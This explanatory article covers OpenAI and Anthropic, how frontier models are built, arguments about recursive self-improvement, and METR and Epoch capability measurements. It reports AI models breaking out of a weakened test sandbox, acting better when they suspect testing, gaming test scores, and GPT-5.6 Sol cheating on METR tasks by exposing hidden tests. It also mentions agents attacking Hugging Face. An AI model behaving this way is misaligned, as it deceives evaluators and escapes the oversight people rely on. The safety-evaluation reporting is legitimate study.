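# The race between OpenAI and Anthropic toward AI that improves itself

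## OpenAI, Anthropic and how a frontier model is made

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, both based in San Francisco, that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Their newest products are frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, and staff at both companies now use such models to help develop the next ones. Development happens in stages, each with a different mix of human work and computation, so whether AI could one day do all of it depends on what each stage involves.

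### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI, the older of the two companies, in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donations did not cover the cost of the computers it needed, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm, still under the nonprofit's control, into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a social mission against the interests of shareholders.

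Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and five other former colleagues, after disagreements over OpenAI's direction. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, though the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

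Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that people worried about AI have reason to start a company to build it, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build it. In his view, a careful company near the front can publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and can attract staff and customers who then press its rivals to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus more bluntly. He takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", or getting AI to build its own successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI is in much the same position, since a company that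 means to steer the arrival of general AI has to stay close to the front.

As of December 2026, OpenAI's leading models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. Anthropic's leading models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that these are the same model with different filters. Fable is on general sale, and its filters block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic supplies it mainly to organisations it has vetted. For routine work, Anthropic recommends a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

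TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of the Anthropic pair to 9 November and the OpenAI pair to 17 November. Astra and Fable have the same list price and are close in quality. Mowshowitz, writing that month, had them level on the capabilities index of the research organisation Epoch AI (the ECI, a single score computed from many tests), with Fable three points ahead on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point behind Astra. According to OpenAI's own figures in its announcement, Astra beats Fable on several tests of professional work at a small fraction of the cost.

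### From an idea to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The input is text split into tokens, which are fragments somewhat shorter than a word on average, and the output is a prediction of the next token. Developers make a model by choosing the procedure and then finding good values for the weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Nearly every stage involves both.

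The first stage is the research idea, which takes people's time and almost no computation. Someone proposes a different network design, say, or a new way of scoring the model's answers. Great ideas arrive years apart. Anthropic names two: the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, and the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on any one token. Between such ideas, people scale something up, see what breaks and repair it. Anthropic's staff, working with AI, now produce far more small ideas than the company can pursue, so the hard part is choosing among them.

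Small experiments help with the choice. Researchers train two little models, one with the proposed change and one without, and compare them. They keep the models little because of the arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A trial version with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the text needs 6 × 10²⁰, which is one ten-thousandth as much. The first figure is an example of training compute, the computation spent on the final training of a model. The second belongs to experiment compute, the computation spent on trials that decide how to train it. Ten thousand such trials would cost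 as much as the final run.

Researchers plot how the error falls as trial models grow, then extend the curve to estimate how the full-sized model will perform. The estimate can be wrong, because some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Anthropic reports a case from April 2026 in which AI-run experiments on an AI safety problem gave an excellent result that did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The last trials before a big run therefore have to be big too, and a company can afford only a few of them.

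When an experiment yields a better method, the gain is called algorithmic progress, which means more capability from the same computation. If a new training recipe reaches last year's test scores with half the operations, the company is as well off, for that purpose, as if it had doubled its stock of chips. Mixture-of-experts models are one example. A network that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic, and the method is useful because capability falls by much less than that. Buying more chips also yields better models, but it isn't algorithmic progress because the improvement comes from more computation.

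Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of that served paying customers. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion by the outlet's estimate, about five times the figure for a year earlier. The estimate combines final training runs with experiments, so it does not show how much is left for trying out ideas. Research also competes with customers for computing, because Anthropic uses one pool of computers for every purpose and customers want more than the pool can supply.

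Next, staff gather text, code and images for the training data from the web, books and licensed archives. They remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide what share of the data should be mathematics, conversation or, say, Finnish. Small experiments guide those choices too. Existing models now do much of the sorting and write some of the training text, so this stage takes more computation than it used to, though still little compared with what follows.

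In pretraining, the model reads the collected text and predicts each token in turn. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts all the weights very slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that helps it predict the next token. Pretraining is usually the largest single computation in making a model, with many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. People prepare the run, monitor its progress, replace failed hardware and decide whether to continue or return to an earlier point when something looks wrong. A bad decision at the start can waste the whole run, so companies schedule the start date in advance, though they can change it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has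 postponed its next run from November by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (roughly, how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a homework sheet. Developers first train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the score can be whether the repaired program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, a second model scores the attempts, guided by human judgements or written principles.

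The human work here is to devise tasks and scoring rules, and to catch the model when it earns the score without doing the task, for instance by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, since a long task may take thousands of steps and the model must try it many times. Efficient inference (running the model) therefore matters for training as well as for serving customers. Rojas lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference as the three teams that push the frontier at Anthropic. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from those teams to alignment and similar projects.

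Reinforcement learning on long tasks also accounts for much of a model's usefulness as an agent. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result and issues another, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In a case Anthropic describes from its own training operations, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two or three days. Agents can also work in large groups. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000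 agents, all running Fable 5.2, wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up and runs. An Anthropic engineer set the task, and the report of its success comes from Anthropic.

### From a trained model to a product

Developers evaluate a model throughout training, and more intensively at the end. Much of this evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that models can be compared. In SWE-bench, a typical benchmark, the model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from a few per cent to near the maximum in two years. The maximum is often below 100% because some of the questions are faulty. A benchmark with scores near the maximum is called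 saturated, and is no longer useful for distinguishing good models from better ones. Running such tests takes far less computation than training, but people spend a lot of time writing new ones that are hard enough and reading through what the model did.

Developers also test whether a model is dangerous, and outside organisations do some of this work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit METR and a firm named Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The UK AI Security Institute joined them in testing the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the company placed models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside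 the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This drop may partly reflect models behaving better when they suspect they are being tested. The new models voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

By this time the company's own staff are usually using the model. Internal use needs little preparation because a few thousand employees use a small part of the computing that millions of customers would, the company can supervise them, and they can tolerate rough edges. They also have the most to gain, since a better model helps them build the next one.

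Before releasing a model, engineers must also build and tune filters against misuse. In Fable 5.2, these filters pass blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. The company must find enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay. Release also lets rivals train their own systems on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation. These are all reasons to delay release, and a company is freer to wait if it believes it is ahead.

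The clearest recent case is the first Mythos model. In March 2026, Anthropic was asking its research staff how much more they got done with it. In April, the company announced that only selected partners would have access, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The public got a version with added safeguards, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to NPR. Amodei later said that the whole delay ran from February to June and had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post otherwise scornful of the company's claims to restraint. The dates are consistent, although nearly all of them come from Anthropic.

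Delays between training a model and releasing it are not new, and it isn't clear that they are growing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, meaning its training text runs up to that month, and it went on sale in November. Training, testing and any internal use after the cutoff had to fit into about five months. But even a few months' delay matters when new models appear as often as they did in 2026. Someone comparing Astra with Fable is comparing released products, and engineers at either company may already be working with something better.

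## What self-improving AI means, and the argument that it is near

Some AI companies use "self-improvement" for any help that AI gives to its own development, while others keep the term for AI that improves itself without people, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the loose sense, engineers who use an unreleased model to build the next one are already practising self-improvement, and the practice is not very new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that they had not yet achieved self-improvement in the strict sense. Most of what the two companies claim about themselves falls somewhere between these two senses.

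### Five degrees of self-improvement

The mildest degree is assistance. A researcher decides what to do and how, and AI supplies pieces of the work, such as a function or an explanation of an error message. Anthropic says it was at this stage from 2023 to 2025, when its staff copied snippets of code from a chatbot into their text editors.

In directed research, a person sets the task and AI carries out all of it. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is an example. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI announced the goal in autumn 2025 and said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached it. A person must still turn a vague concern, such as the new model seeming worse at geometry, into a well-defined task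 with a recognisable end, which can be the harder part of the job. The definition also sets no required success rate, so a system could do some of these tasks, fail at others and still qualify.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a different milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI system that can do all the coding at a leading AI company well enough to replace the entire coding staff. It is narrower than OpenAI's intern because it covers only coding, but much stricter because the AI must be able to do all of that work. The group treats research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, as a separate ability, so a company with an automated coder could still need people to make those choices.

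In undirected research, AI chooses the questions as well. OpenAI's next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, may or may not fit this category, because descriptions of it differ. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements". Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes one that handles entire research projects, though a person might still assign every project. The Information reports only a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, of "more advanced" research than an intern's. OpenAI's announcement includes no test that outsiders could use in March 2028 to tell whether the company had hit the target.

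In June 2026, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". That includes every stage from gathering data to the final evaluation, not only research. The company said that it was not there yet and that the outcome was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Because the system only has to be "capable of" working alone, people could still choose to stay involved, and Anthropic expects that they would move to oversight and checking the results. Read literally, the definition includes a system whose successor could not build another, but the process is recursive only if each generation can build the next.

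An intelligence explosion is a period in which such self-improvement makes capabilities grow at an increasing rate. AI could build its own successors without causing one. If each model took a year to build the next without help, and each improved on the last by the same margin, researchers would no longer be needed, but capabilities would grow at a steady rate. Progress could also speed up for quite a while with people choosing every experiment, if their tools kept getting better fast enough.

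### Three hard cases

A compiler is a program that translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. When someone thinks of a way to produce faster instructions and adds it to the compiler's code, the old compiler translates the new one, and the new one then translates itself and comes out faster. Translating it again changes nothing more. Developers use this fact to check GCC, a widely used free compiler. They build it in three stages and compare the last two, which should match exactly. A compiler that translates itself this way has literally improved itself, but the gain ends there, because a person still has to devise the next improvement and the compiler's extra speed doesn't change that.

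In AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, AI models do part of the work of improving a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first supplies instructions, an initial version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. Models from Google's Gemini family propose changes, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the best go into a database that the models draw on in the next round. The scores come from running the code, so a model's mistaken assessment that it has found something good doesn't affect them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as the difference between AlphaEvolve and a chatbot.

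Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in a neural network. This made one heavily used routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of its own successors. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming chip, and made another common routine, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster. According to the company, tuning such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

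This is self-improvement, but the amount is small. The two training figures imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by one day, and it would take about seventy rounds of such savings to double the speed. Faster training also doesn't make a model more capable unless the company uses the saving for more training. AlphaEvolve belongs under directed research because people chose what it worked on. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact. AlphaEvolve's largest gains can also be unrelated to self-improvement. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the software firm Schrödinger used it to speed up the training of models of atomic forces about fourfold, which does not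 improve Gemini.

The last case is a company where AI writes most of the code but people choose every experiment, which is close to how OpenAI and Anthropic described themselves in 2026. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". Such a company has no automated coder, because people still write some of the code, and its AI is not building its own successor. The work would soon stop without people to decide what to do next.

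The boundary is less clear in practice. In Anthropic's AI-run safety project of April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The agents' research was undirected, but within limits that people had set. Anthropic also argues that the boundary matters less than it seems. If people spend most of their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and AI does the rest, each person directs far more work than before. Such a company might speed up a great deal without ever meeting the definition of recursive self-improvement.

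### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The idea that machines might design better machines is much older than OpenAI and Anthropic. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in the 1950s of an "explosion". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled it.

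His best-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

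"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. It also assumes that the machine would be willing. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

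1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war or a decision not to use it.

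Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He argues that the step to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but he observes that it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

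The step to AI++ is Good's, and Chalmers finds the hidden assumption in it. He calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols,

Gₙ₊₁ ≥ δ × Gₙ, with δ greater than 1,

where Gₙ is the ability of the nth generation and δ is the factor by which the first artificial designer exceeded its human makers. If δ is 1.1, ability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the total levels off at about 21%, however many generations follow.

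Chalmers shows that G can be any ability, not only general intelligence, as long as increasing it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggests programming as a candidate. A system that was very good at building AI could therefore start the process without surpassing people at everything, as Good's machine had to. Its other abilities, such as medicine or diplomacy, would then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlated with its skill at building AI, and Chalmers leaves open how strong that correlation is.

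He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 1996 that if computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says. The calculation also assumes that only the designers' thinking takes time, but faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky later gave up the argument.

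The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only relative to human beings and using a measure of intelligence that nobody has developed. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so the argument depends on choosing a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Prinz (2013) made several objections and thought the most serious was that human life may end long before any of this happens.

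Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, meaning that people or the machines might choose not to continue. When he discussed this idea with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the government would not block such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

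### The present argument

The argument now made about OpenAI and Anthropic starts from companies that already use AI in research, so it can do without brain emulation and evolution. It comes down to five premises:

1. The abilities that AI research calls for are growing fast.
2. The companies can hand that research over to AI.
3. Handing it over speeds up progress.
4. The speed-up feeds on itself, because better models do the research better still.
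5. Competition keeps the companies from holding back.

If all five premises are true, AI will soon be building its own successors, at an increasing pace. But all five together are less likely to be true than any one alone. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

Much of the support for this argument comes from companies that stand to gain if investors believe it. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of its research. But the argument also persuades people who would like the companies to stop. Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that research at Anthropic was coming closer and closer to full autonomy, and called the attempt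 "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Both companies say the relevant abilities are growing fast. OpenAI reports that its agents generally succeeded more often at researchers' tasks as 2026 went on. Anthropic says the rate of improvement is rising. The premise would be false if progress were about to level off. Anthropic describes this possibility but thinks it unlikely, because none of its measures has leveled off so far. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential. The premise would also fail if models kept improving at work with a checkable answer but not at judging which problems matter.

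The argument requires that AI can take over research, and each company claims about half of this. Both say that AI can carry out research tasks but that people still choose the goals. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the judgement needed to choose them. Its first reply to this doubt is that models may learn judgement, as they learned to explain jokes. Its second is that most progress comes from the routine work of scaling up and repairing what breaks, which Claude does well. A sceptic can answer that deciding which of a hundred broken things to fix also takes judgement. The premise would be false only if AI continued to lack such judgement and this held research back.

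Both companies say that AI speeds up their research. OpenAI calls the effect meaningful, but warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because computing and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it. Anthropic says that AI already makes it "move much faster". But a company can move faster without producing better models any sooner, if the extra work was hardly worth doing. The claim that AI speeds up research is false if the models would have improved just as quickly with the same chips and staff but no AI. According to Marketplace, METR has estimated that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of a recent doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve on certain tasks.

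The claim that the speed-up feeds on itself comes mainly from Anthropic. The company holds that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", and thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development while people set the directions. It regards full recursive self-improvement as plausible, and says the pace would then depend only on computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. OpenAI says it is making progress toward recursive self-improvement, but its announcement does not claim that each improvement will come sooner than the last. The speed-up will not feed on itself if improvements become harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them. In that case, handing research to AI might still make a large difference, such as doubling the pace of progress, but the pace would not keep rising.

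Neither company says outright that competition will keep it from holding back, though Anthropic comes closer. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if it bought time, and expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the front verifiably did the same. It says a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in the lead. OpenAI writes that rapid self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue" and promises to slow or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause and Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run count against the premise, but only weakly, because a company can lose a few weeks without losing its place. The premise would be false if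 a company held back long enough to fall clearly behind and still did not resume, or if an agreement or a law bound all the companies.

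## How fast capabilities are growing

The argument's first premise is that AI models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. Both companies say this about their own models, and outsiders measure it too. The two most cited outside measures are METR's time horizon, which mainly covers software work, and Epoch AI's broader capabilities index.

### How METR computes a time horizon

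A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. The current set has 228 tasks, and a program scores each answer. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about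 four people usually attempt each task, but that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Next, an agent attempts every task, normally six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated. METR now knows how long each task takes a person and how often the model succeeds at it, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

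Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and can be much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first published figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. With natural logarithms, these figures imply a b of about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% means raising the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which takes about three and a half halvings, from 289 minutes to 27. The curve is flat enough that the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour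 one.

The 50% in a model's time horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR examined how GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to a working week

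The series below combines METR's estimates, as listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), with The Decoder's figure for Opus 4.5 and METR's own figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
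| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling every four to five months. The latest estimates are much less certain than the earliest. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show clearly at what task length its success rate falls. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Human data for long tasks is also limited, as only five of the 31 in the set have measured human times, according to METR (2026).

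Published doubling times for the length of tasks AI can complete differ mainly because they start from different dates. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. METR suspected a faster pace since 2024 but had few models to go on. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged task set and got a doubling time of 89 days for those released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. For the whole series since 2019, it still got more than six months. The 89-day figure is probably somewhat too short, because in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

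*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts one forecaster's prediction, based on the older trend, that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 got halfway to 24 hours in February.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A possible bias in how METR assigned tasks remains untested. If it gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and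 the doubling time could change.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, with the early part of the curve. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This makes the climb from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks in the table. It doesn't affect the later climb, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

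### What cheating did to the June figures

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates of its time horizon, depending on how it treated the model's cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) considers none of the three a robust measurement.

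METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and much of it occurred on long tasks. Dropping those runs left no data for several of the tasks that are most informative about a strong model's ability. It isn't obvious how to score a run with cheating. Marking it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success overstates that ability.

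Using other evidence, including benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of competing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures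 fit the older series fairly well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled every four months between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, though METR used different tasks for the two models.

### Epoch's index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because a test reveals little about the differences between models when they all fail it or all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Hardly any test is informative about both GPT-4 and Astra, but models released between them have scores on both older and newer tests, and these overlapping results allow the two to be compared on the same scale.

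The method resembles METR's. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A fitting program finds the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce all the known scores. The resulting capabilities are the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index can include almost any test, but as a result its points have no natural meaning, unlike METR's hours. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and so a better idea of whether a small lead is real.

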